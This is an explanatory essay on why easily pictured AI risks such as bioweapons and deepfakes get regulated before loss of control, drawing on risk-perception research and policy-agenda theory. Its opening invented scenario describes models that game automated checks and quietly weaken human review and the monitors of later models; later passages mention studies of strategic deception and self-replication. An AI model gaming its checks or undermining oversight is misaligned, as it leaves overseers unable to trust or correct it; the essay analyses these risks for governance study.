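# Why AI risks that are easy to picture are regulated before those that are not

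## What makes one AI risk easier to picture than another?

Governments and AI companies have written at length about some dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. They seem to have addressed others later or more briefly, such as AI systems that escape their developers' control. One proposed explanation is that people in authority act first on the dangers they can picture. To judge that explanation, we need some idea of what makes a danger easy to picture, and two invented scenarios of about equal length are a useful start.

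In one scenario, a man with a grudge and some training in biology asks a chatbot to help him make a pathogen. The chatbot answers his questions over several months and tells him where his attempts went wrong. He grows the organism in a rented room and releases it in a crowded railway station. Within a week, hospitals notice a cluster of unusual fevers. Laboratories identify the organism, health officials trace the cases to the station, and the police find the man through his purchases. Thousands of people have died. The company behind the chatbot hands over the conversations, and a prosecutor reads them out in court.

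In the other scenario, a company trains a model by rewarding it whenever automated checks judge that it has finished a software task. The model learns to aim at passing the checks, which is close to what the company wanted but not the same. The company then puts copies of the model to work on its own research, including the systems that monitor later models. Human review gets in the way of passing checks, so the copies weaken it through small changes that each look reasonable. By the time engineers find out, they can no longer tell which of their tools report accurately. Over the following months, the copies somehow end up in control of things that nobody can take back.

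Readers have seen nearly all the events in the pathogen story before, in the news or in a crime drama. Much of the story about the model has to explain why software would work against its makers, and it says only that the harm happens "somehow". Published lists of scenarios can also give more detail about misuse than about loss of control. The overview in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how AI could lead to disaster, divides catastrophic misuse into a cyber case and a weapons case, but covers loss of control in one general phrase.

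### The basic terms

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The system may work exactly as its designers intended, as Grey and Segerie note in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The pathogen story is an example of the type of misuse that policy documents call CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Both scenarios assume a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

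Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, which can happen without anyone intending it. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, without making the answers more correct.

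Loss of control is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Laws and news reports often use it for much smaller events. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, for example, counts a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended as loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition and proposed three degrees: deviation, which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They also found that in aviation the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its flight path, and in cybersecurity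 that somebody has gained unauthorised access to personal data.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even authors who discuss loss of control at length seldom establish what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose some control to systems far less capable than themselves. This may well be a better definition, but it adds another meaning to a term that already has several. A legislator who hears "loss of control" could picture a misbehaving program or human extinction.

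### Two senses of "legible"

In November 2025, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, distinguished between "legible" and "illegible" safety problems. A problem is legible if company leaders and government policymakers find it obvious or can understand it, and are therefore unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may go ahead without a solution. Dai treats legibility as a spectrum, and he drew the distinction for an argument about which problems researchers should work on. His definition predicts that leaders who understand a problem will probably wait for a solution, which is doubtful, since they can understand a danger and still accept it for the sake of profit or a lead over rivals. Without that prediction, a legible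 risk is one that company leaders and policymakers readily see and understand.

The word "legible" has an older use in political science. James C. Scott applied it to what a state can see of the society it governs, in his book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) and later in a Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010). For example, the road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford is called the Guilford Road in Durham and the Durham Road in Guilford. These names work for residents but not for an ambulance dispatcher, and state maps call the road Route 77. Permanent surnames, censuses and land surveys similarly let an official who knew nobody in a village identify, count and tax its people. Until 1917, France taxed doors and windows because an assessor could count them from outside to estimate the size of a house. Peasants then built houses with fewer openings,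 which harmed their health.

Computing power has a similar role in AI law to that of the windows. Regulators can count the operations that went into a training run and use the count as a rough measure of what the model can do. Dai uses "legible" for what leaders grasp, and Scott uses it for what an office can count and administer, so a risk may be legible in only one sense. For example, a minister may understand very well how AI could help a small group seize power and still have nothing to measure, while an agency can register large training runs without any idea of what might go wrong in one.

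### Five properties behind the word

People may call a risk easy to picture for several reasons, one of which is that it involves a human wrongdoer. *AI doomsday scenarios and how to guard against them*, a column from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, calls the chance that a misaligned AI might wipe out humanity by accident vanishingly small, but takes seriously the possibility that a malevolent person or state would use AI to build a bioweapon. The column takes the risk with a wrongdoer more seriously, but it would be unfair to attribute this to imagination alone, because the column also gives the reason that current models obey the law and avoid harm by default.

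A risk is also easier to picture when its mechanism is familiar. Most people know roughly how an infection spreads, but few know how training could give a model a goal that nobody chose. Precedent helps too. The anthrax letters of 2001 showed, long before today's chatbots, that someone would carry out a biological attack, whereas a full loss of control over an AI has never happened.

A risk is also easier to picture when it has a measurable sign, something an official could point to as evidence that the danger is growing. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-replication. They judged the evidence "weakly plausible" overall, a grade that reflects its quality and direction and is not a probability.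 None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold outside the test setting. For the most dangerous behaviours this may never change, since no responsible laboratory would let a system escape to test whether it can. Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control may look less well proven than risks with simpler causes, even where the danger is comparable. Their evidence stops with models from mid-2025, so it describes what was available to lawmakers before the incidents of 2026.

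Finally, an agency may already be responsible for the risk. The Korea AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as CBRN and cybersecurity, according to Uuk and colleagues. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied 684 federal documents and saw gaps mostly where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. They did not test this interpretation against other explanations.

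The table applies the five properties to five risks, and its entries are rough judgments. "Interacting agents" covers failures that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes as arising from interactions between two or more AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

| Risk | Human wrongdoer | Familiar mechanism | Precedent | Measurable sign | Agency in charge |
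|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted bioweapons | Yes | Yes: infection | Attacks without AI | Partly: tests of how much a model helps a novice | Yes: health, security and AI bodies |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Yes: a faked photograph | Many cases | Yes: the image, though totals are uncertain | Yes: police and courts |
| Loss of control | Not needed | No | None at full scale | Disputed: tests in artificial settings | In a few countries |
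| Interacting agents | Usually none | Hardly | Partial: crashes involving trading programs | Weak: hard to locate the failure | None clearly |
| Concentration of power | Sometimes | Yes, but slow | Many without AI | Partly: market share, with no agreed danger point | Partly: competition authorities |

The columns are not independent. An agency usually exists because an earlier legislature saw a danger and passed a law, and the agency then produces statistics and experts who make the danger still easier to see. If having an agency counts as part of what makes a risk legible, the finding that legible risks have more law is partly circular.

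Concentration of power doesn't fit the pattern in the table. Monopolies and coups have a long history, and most people can imagine both. Yet Dai includes concentration of power in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of dangers he has tried to make clearer to others, and Hung and colleagues found the subject in only 21 of their 684 documents. Interacting agents, which score badly in almost every column, appeared in nine.

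### Why loss of control resists a story

The scenario about the model says "somehow" because a narrator cannot predict exactly how a more intelligent agent would reach its goal. When the novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write about an intelligence beyond the human, the editor John Campbell rejected the attempt: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the difficulty with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as the program by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves, although they still knew that it would play to win.

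Suppose a spectator watching Deep Blue play chess sees 20 legal moves and, having no better idea, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. If a program that picked its moves at random from those same odds replaced Deep Blue, the spectator's forecast of the next move would stay the same. The forecast of the result would change, because Deep Blue will probably win and the random player will probably lose. An unexpected move by the random player is most likely a blunder, whereas an unexpected move by Deep Blue most likely means that the spectator has missed something. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this combination, in which an observer grows less sure of a capable system's exact actions and more sure of their outcome.

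A story about an AI system has to describe the specific steps the system takes, while a forecast can leave them out. If a narrator can't predict those steps but supplies one anyway, such as the system copying itself to a rented server, the listener may reasonably feel that blocking that step solves the problem. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that even a program less competent than people overall could be unpredictable if it searches where people find it hard to look.

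The chess comparison has a weak point. Deep Blue's programmers could predict the result because they knew its goal, but a misaligned model's goal is in doubt. The usual answer is that some intermediate steps, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, serve almost any goal, so one can predict them without knowing the goal. A sceptic may fairly reply that the listener must then accept one unfamiliar premise in support of another.

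Films can make an abstract AI risk easier to picture. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner observes that there are few real-world comparisons for highly general AI, and he is surprised only that people do not fall back on *The Terminator* more often. The film has a villain and recognisable weapons, which the argument about general AI lacks. But audiences know it is fiction, and people who dismiss its robots may believe they have also dismissed the risk. The image works better for campaigners against autonomous weapons, who call them "killer robots", according to Good Authority, because the phrase refers to military equipment that an army would have to buy and deploy.

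Films do not seem to make their audience afraid of AI. In a University of Delaware survey, 55 per cent of Americans who did not watch science fiction favoured developing AI, and support was higher among fans. People who like technology may watch more science fiction, so the survey does not show that films reassure anyone, but it also does not support the idea that a vivid image is enough to alarm people.

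Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she reports that some people assume a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She advises against opening with how the danger would arise. She begins instead with the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies called the risk of extinction a global priority. By her account, one in three of the lawmakers went on to support the campaign in public. ControlAI is reporting on its own work, and lawmakers who accept such a meeting are probably more open to the message than their colleagues, so the share is weak evidence of opinion in parliament as a whole.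 Still, a fair number of politicians accepted a danger on authority without a detailed picture of it.

A risk that was hard to picture in 2023 can also become easier to picture through comparison with a familiar industry. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. It reported that people outside the AI companies increasingly heard the warnings about AI as a safety alarm of that kind. The comparison doesn't explain how AI would cause a catastrophe, but it links the risk to an industry whose safety duties and inspectors are already familiar.

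### Three claims in one

The statement that governments regulate AI risks according to how easily people can picture them includes claims about both timing and detail. The first is that governments regulate easily pictured risks earlier, which can be checked by comparing the dates of rules of the same kind. The second is that the rules for these risks are stricter, with named duties, thresholds and penalties, while hard-to-picture risks get a mention or a request for study. Checking the second claim requires reading the laws themselves, since a law can mention loss of control early but require almost nothing.

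The causal claim is that some risks are regulated earlier because they are easier to picture, and it could be false even if the other two claims are true. Sexual deepfakes are a poor test of it because they already have victims, and lawmakers may be responding to that harm. AI-assisted bioweapons are a better comparison with loss of control, because in both cases the feared catastrophe lies in the future and the evidence comes largely from tests of models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though this is far from proof that they would. If AI-assisted bioweapons were still regulated earlier and more strictly than loss of control, past harm cannot be the reason. The reason might be that they are easier to picture, but it might also be that health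 and security agencies were already working on biological weapons before chatbots existed.

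## Do people think a danger more likely when they can imagine it?

Governments may regulate AI-assisted bioweapons before loss of control because bioweapons are easier to picture. The usual explanation is that picturing a danger makes it seem more likely to the people who write the rules. Psychologists have tested this idea since the early 1970s, mostly on students and with topics unrelated to AI, and the results are more mixed than popular accounts suggest.

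### Judging by memory

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the availability heuristic, which is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, since common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. It goes wrong when examples are easy to remember for some other reason.

In one of their ten studies, 152 people judged whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, and 105 people said most of the letters were more common in first place. In another study, people heard the names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex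 with the famous names.

The result for famous names has held up better. McKelvie (1997) found it again with new lists. The letter result is weaker evidence, because Tversky and Kahneman chose their five letters from the eight consonants that are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. Most consonants are more common as the first letter, so a person who knew only that would have got all five wrong without searching for examples. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider range of letters and did not find the predicted bias.

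In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause of death in each of 106 pairs killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents together, but only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose strokes. Most of the students thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. In a later experiment, people who had been told about these biases still could not correct for them.

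Newspapers may influence which dangers people think likely. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) reported in *Facts vs. Fears* that two American newspapers had printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. They added that what readers think important could also influence what newspapers print.

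This became one of the best-known findings about risk, but later data support only part of it. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the American data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, of the same causes of death. In all three countries, the media covered dramatic causes more than their share of deaths justified. The Americans of the 1970s also overestimated these causes, but the Germans and the Swiss did not, and the pooled data favoured there being no such bias by about seven to one. Apart from the true death rates, the best predictor of people's estimates was how many cases they could recall among people they knew. So people may still judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, but they seem to discount examples they have only read about.

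Pachur notes that the media may still influence what the public worries about and what politicians discuss. His result also concerns deaths that happen every year. Neither newspapers nor friends can supply an example of a catastrophe that has never happened, so anyone who wants an example has to imagine it.

### Judging by imagination

At the end of their paper, Tversky and Kahneman speculated about how people judge events that seem too unusual for the past to be a guide. They suggested that people try to construct a story leading from the present to the event, and consider the event impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind. They also suspected that people consider only simple stories, in which few things change at once, and assume an opponent has less initiative than they do. If they are right, people would struggle to construct a story about loss of control, which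 involves several changes that affect each other and an opponent that plans. None of the paper's ten studies tested these ideas.

The closest test in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) was a puzzle about committees. People estimated how many different committees of a given size could be formed from a group of ten. The answer is 45 for committees of two and also for committees of eight, because every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight. But small committees are easier to picture, and the median estimates were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. *Judgment under Uncertainty* calls this a bias of imaginability and gives the risks of an expedition as another example. The expedition will seem very dangerous if someone describes many difficulties vividly, but people may badly underestimate its risks if some of the dangers are hard to conceive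 of. Others now explain AI policy in almost the same way, though a puzzle about committees is weak evidence for that explanation.

Imagining a specific event can make people think it more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when a company later offered it, which suggests that imagining an event can also affect behaviour.

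In all these experiments, people could imagine the event without much trouble. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested what happens when people find it difficult, in a 1985 experiment later reprinted in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012). This is the closest test of the explanation for AI policy. Students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, while others read about symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as a vague sense of disorientation and an inflamed liver. Half of each group only read the description, and the other half also imagined having the disease and wrote down what it would be like.

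Students who imagined having a disease with easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, trying to imagine them made students think the disease less likely than if they had only read about it. They apparently took their own difficulty as a sign that the disease was improbable. Experiments on memory found a similar effect. People asked to recall many of their own risky habits find it harder than people asked to recall a few, and they conclude that they are at lower risk, even though they have listed more evidence of danger.

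If this carries over to AI, asking a sceptical minister to imagine exactly how a model would escape human control could do more harm than good. This would support García Martínez's advice not to open a briefing with the mechanism. But the experiment used students and a made-up illness, it measured their sense of personal risk, and no large replication of it seems to exist. It also varied how hard the outcome was to imagine, whereas most people can imagine loss of control well enough from films but find it hard to imagine the steps that lead there.

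In an experiment closer to a public policy decision, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. On average, people offered $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death from any cause. Cover for any cause includes terrorism, so it cannot be worth less. People who considered cover for mechanical failure alone offered $10.31, so the two partial policies together would have sold for about twice the price of the complete one. The difference between the terrorism and any-cause offers is modest and the study was small, but it shows how a specific, vivid cause can attract at least as much money as a general category that contains it.

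### What a list leaves out

Laws and company rules usually name risks in a list, so it matters how people read lists. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start. It had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some participants saw the complete tree, while others saw one from which the researchers had removed three branches. Slovic and colleagues give the results:

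| Branch | Complete tree (93 people) | Shortened tree (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1 | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 |

The three missing branches accounted for 39 of every 100 failures. People who saw the shortened tree should have moved all 39 to "all other problems", raising it from 7.8 to 46.8. They raised it only to 14.0 and spread nearly all the rest over the battery, the fuel system and the engine. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall.

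Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience made the same mistake. They should have put 44.1 failures under "all other problems" but put only 21.5 there. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics accounted for about two fifths of the missing failures and ordinary people for about a sixth. But only 16 mechanics saw the shortened tree.

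The effect is well established, but its cause is less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes belong under which branch of the fault tree, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The last isn't really a failure of imagination. A member of parliament who reads an official list of AI risks has good reason to assume experts compiled it with care, and will underrate whatever they left out.

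Participants in the car experiments also gave a branch about the same weight whether the tree described it fully or only named it, which fits poorly with the idea that detail makes a danger seem more likely. If AI risks work the same way, a short entry for loss of control in an official list would have much of the effect of a long one on how likely readers think it is. But the number of branches did matter. When the researchers presented one set of problems as two branches, participants blamed it for about 30 per cent more failures than when it was a single branch.

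Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a general theory of this effect, called support theory. In the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which reflects the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true, and not its alternative B, is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If someone divides A into two separate possibilities, A1 and A2, their combined support is at least as great as the support for A:

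s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Suppose that "misuse" and "loss of control" each have a support of 1. A person who considers only these two would give each a probability of 50 per cent. If a report divides misuse into cyberattacks and weapons, each with a support of 0.7, the support for misuse rises to 1.4 out of a total of 2.4. Its probability rises to 58 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new. The essay on AI disasters set in 2030 divides the risks this way.

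In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated that natural causes accounted for 58 per cent of deaths. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73 per cent. Many later studies have also found that estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole. Naming a few examples within a single question raises the estimate less reliably. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that typical examples made little difference and untypical ones lowered the estimate. Listing strange ways to lose control of an AI might therefore make losing control seem less likely.

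Each further event that has to happen makes a story less probable, since the probability of A and B together can never exceed the probability of A alone. Rating the combination as more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and the average answer was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, even though the first group's question already included that scenario.

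Researchers have reproduced the conjunction fallacy many times, although it is less common when people are asked how many out of 100 cases fit a description. The fallacy is a reason to distrust the story of the man who releases a pathogen in a railway station. The rented room, the station and the suspicious purchases make the story easier to believe, but each detail makes that exact story less likely. Supporters of stricter rules on loss of control can benefit from the same error, since a month-by-month account of an AI takeover will probably convince more readers than simply saying that one is possible.

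### Dread and the unknown

Another line of research, known as the psychometric paradigm, seems to predict that governments would deal with loss of control first. From the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate large numbers of hazards on many scales, such as how new, voluntary and frightening each one was, then looked for patterns in the ratings. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic reported that two factors explained most of the differences among 81 hazards. Hazards that score high on "dread" seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in whom they hurt. Those that score high on the "unknown" factor seem new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science.

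The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated. The unknown factor mattered much less. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated an early version of the survey almost 40 years later and found much the same two factors, so the pattern appears to be stable.

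Loss of control over AI would presumably score high on both. It is uncontrollable by definition, could kill everyone, and is new and hard to observe. If public dread determined what governments regulate, we would expect them to have regulated loss of control before deepfakes.

The two lines of research could both be right if people have to picture a danger to dread it. Slovic and colleagues noted that people dreaded nuclear power but not medical X-rays, although both involve radiation, and suggested that people's image of nuclear power came from the bomb. People can picture a terrible outcome from a technology they poorly understand. This fits the idea that imaginability matters, but a comparison of two technologies is weak support, particularly because X-rays are also given by doctors and have an obvious benefit.

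A better-supported answer is that the surveys named the hazards, and people can dread a danger they see on a questionnaire even if they would never have thought of it themselves. In the fault-tree experiments, people gave little weight to causes that nobody had named for them, and officials deciding what to work on often begin without a complete list. A 2023 survey of American adults by the research group Rethink Priorities shows the same gap for AI, with far more people agreeing with a warning than ranking the danger first. About 59 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When asked which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction, only about 4 per cent chose AI, while about 42 per cent chose nuclear war.

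These answers also show that people can want action against a danger they think unlikely if it is bad enough. The experiments on imagination mostly measured how likely people thought a danger was, while the psychometric surveys covered perceived risk and regulation, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Public demand may also have little influence on the order in which governments act. Laws may depend more on sudden disasters, or on alarm that attracts publicity and grows because of it.

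A danger can also become easier to imagine as people discuss it. Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about storing nuclear waste in salt by listing every way it could leak and explaining why each is improbable. The audience may leave thinking only that more could go wrong than they had realized. In the 1970s, biologists warned that experiments with recombinant DNA might create dangerous organisms. The more people discussed this hypothetical danger, the more real it seemed, and some of the biologists came to regret raising it. A danger that is hard to picture may therefore attract strong demands for regulation after a few years of public argument, even if the evidence for it has hardly changed.

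### Are officials any different?

Most participants in these experiments were students or other members of the public, without the advisers, briefings and time to reflect that ministers and legislators have. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone as the citizens to most of the errors. They were more willing to continue a failing policy because of what had already been spent on it, they favoured an option more when it was presented as the status quo, and their attitude to risk changed depending on whether outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost. Stolwijk and Vis (2021) found the conjunction fallacy among local politicians in the Netherlands.

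So there is little reason to think that holding office protects people from errors of judgment in general. But none of these tasks had politicians imagine a danger and then say how likely they thought it was, so they did not test the step that the explanation for AI policy needs. The evidence on experts is a little more relevant. Besides the mechanics, Slovic and colleagues mention seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did. Their error was overconfidence rather than a failure to imagine, but the two are related because people who can think of few ways for a system to fail will tend to trust it too much.

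Officials also work in institutions, which may correct these errors or make them worse. If a health ministry has a department for biological threats, its staff will keep working on pathogens even if nobody there finds them easy to picture. If no department works on loss of control of AI, the subject may get attention only when somebody happens to think of it.

### How the public ranks AI risks

Some critics of the debate about extinction have feared that a spectacular but remote danger would distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present problems such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.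 The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

Gilardi concludes, in the University of Zurich's account of the study, that the public debate should not be "either-or". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that Hoes had publicly called the extinction risk "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was unlikely to favour the people who warn about it. Still, the experiments measured concern shortly after people had read a few headlines. They are weak evidence about parliaments, where time for hearings and bills is limited and one subject may well displace another even if voters care about both.

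People's greater concern about present harms is consistent with the idea that they respond to what they can picture, but it is weak evidence for it. Bias and misinformation are easier to picture than extinction, but they are also already happening, which is a good reason to worry about them more. The effect of the catastrophic headlines is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the idea. A headline has no room to explain how AI would cause a catastrophe, yet people still became more worried. Similarly, participants in the car experiments gave weight to a branch that the diagram only named.

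Worry may not lead to action, however. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of them from organisations that work on public communication or AI policy, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They give several psychological reasons, including that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health did more to raise concern about AI. Imaginability is only part of this account, since most people can easily picture their own death but prefer not to.

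All of these surveys predate the incidents of 2026, in which models acted outside their developers' control, and opinion may have changed since. In them, people accepted warnings about extinction when presented with them but seldom put that danger first. A politician who wanted to regulate loss of control at the time could have expected approval from voters but little pressure to act.

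## How does a vivid danger become law, and when does an invisible one?

Many proposals go years without becoming law because voters approve of them but don't press for them. Political scientists have studied how such proposals eventually pass, mostly in health, transport and environmental policy. Their theories explain fairly well why governments often act soon after a disaster. They have more difficulty explaining the few cases in which governments restricted something before anyone could point to a victim.

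### Windows for a new law

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy to learn why officials suddenly take up some subjects and ignore others. He built on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions and decision-makers often exist independently and combine unpredictably, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

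Kingdon described three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains the proposals that civil servants, academics and campaigners develop, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream covers elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A proposal has a real chance when all three meet in a "policy window", a short period when officials care about a problem, have a workable solution available and see some advantage in adopting it. Usually a committed advocate, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, has to bring the streams together. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the solution may have to exist beforehand, because attention often moves on before anyone can write one from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone can use them.

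In Kingdon's account, a problem gets attention through a change in some indicator, a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. A risk without visible victims can't produce a crisis, and few policymakers will have experienced it, which leaves indicators and symbols. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the expensive CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. He thought symbols worked by capturing something people already vaguely sensed, so a symbol would do little to draw attention to a danger nobody had thought about. We should therefore expect regulation of such a risk to take a long time, unless its advocates have a finished proposal ready when some other event creates an opportunity to pass it.

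This prediction is rather loose. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report that critics fault studies using the framework for failing to define and measure its main concepts consistently. Once a law has passed, an analyst can almost always describe it as a meeting of the three streams.

In 1997 Thomas Birkland made one part of the theory easier to test by defining a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He then measured how much more attention the subject received in the two years after such an event. Gradual harm can hardly meet this definition, and neither can a danger that specialists have discussed for decades, so his approach predicts no sudden rise in attention for either.

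The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 meets every condition. Television showed oil-covered animals in the Alaskan wilderness, and in August 1990 Congress passed an oil pollution law after some 15 years of argument over who should pay for spills. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper marked as work in progress, Birkland (2019) gives events a smaller role than he did in his earlier work. They can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but they may also change nothing. People can also disagree about what an event means. After the nuclear accident at Fukushima in 2011, different countries drew different conclusions.

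### How talk makes a danger grow

A danger can also reach the agenda because people keep talking about it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines the availability heuristic with two social processes. People who know little about a risk reasonably take others' alarm as evidence, and people who doubt the risk may keep quiet, or even join in, to avoid seeming callous. Both responses add to the alarm the next person hears, and examples of the danger come to mind more and more easily. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and they call the people who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

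Kuran and Sunstein's account of Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, shows that a cascade doesn't need a known victim. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated from early animal tests that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported this in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then schools had removed apples from their lunchrooms. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market that year. Kuran and Sunstein point out that no official wanted to tell worried parents to wait for more research, so the public heard less from the doubters than it might have. They also acknowledge that some scientists thought the campaign was well founded.

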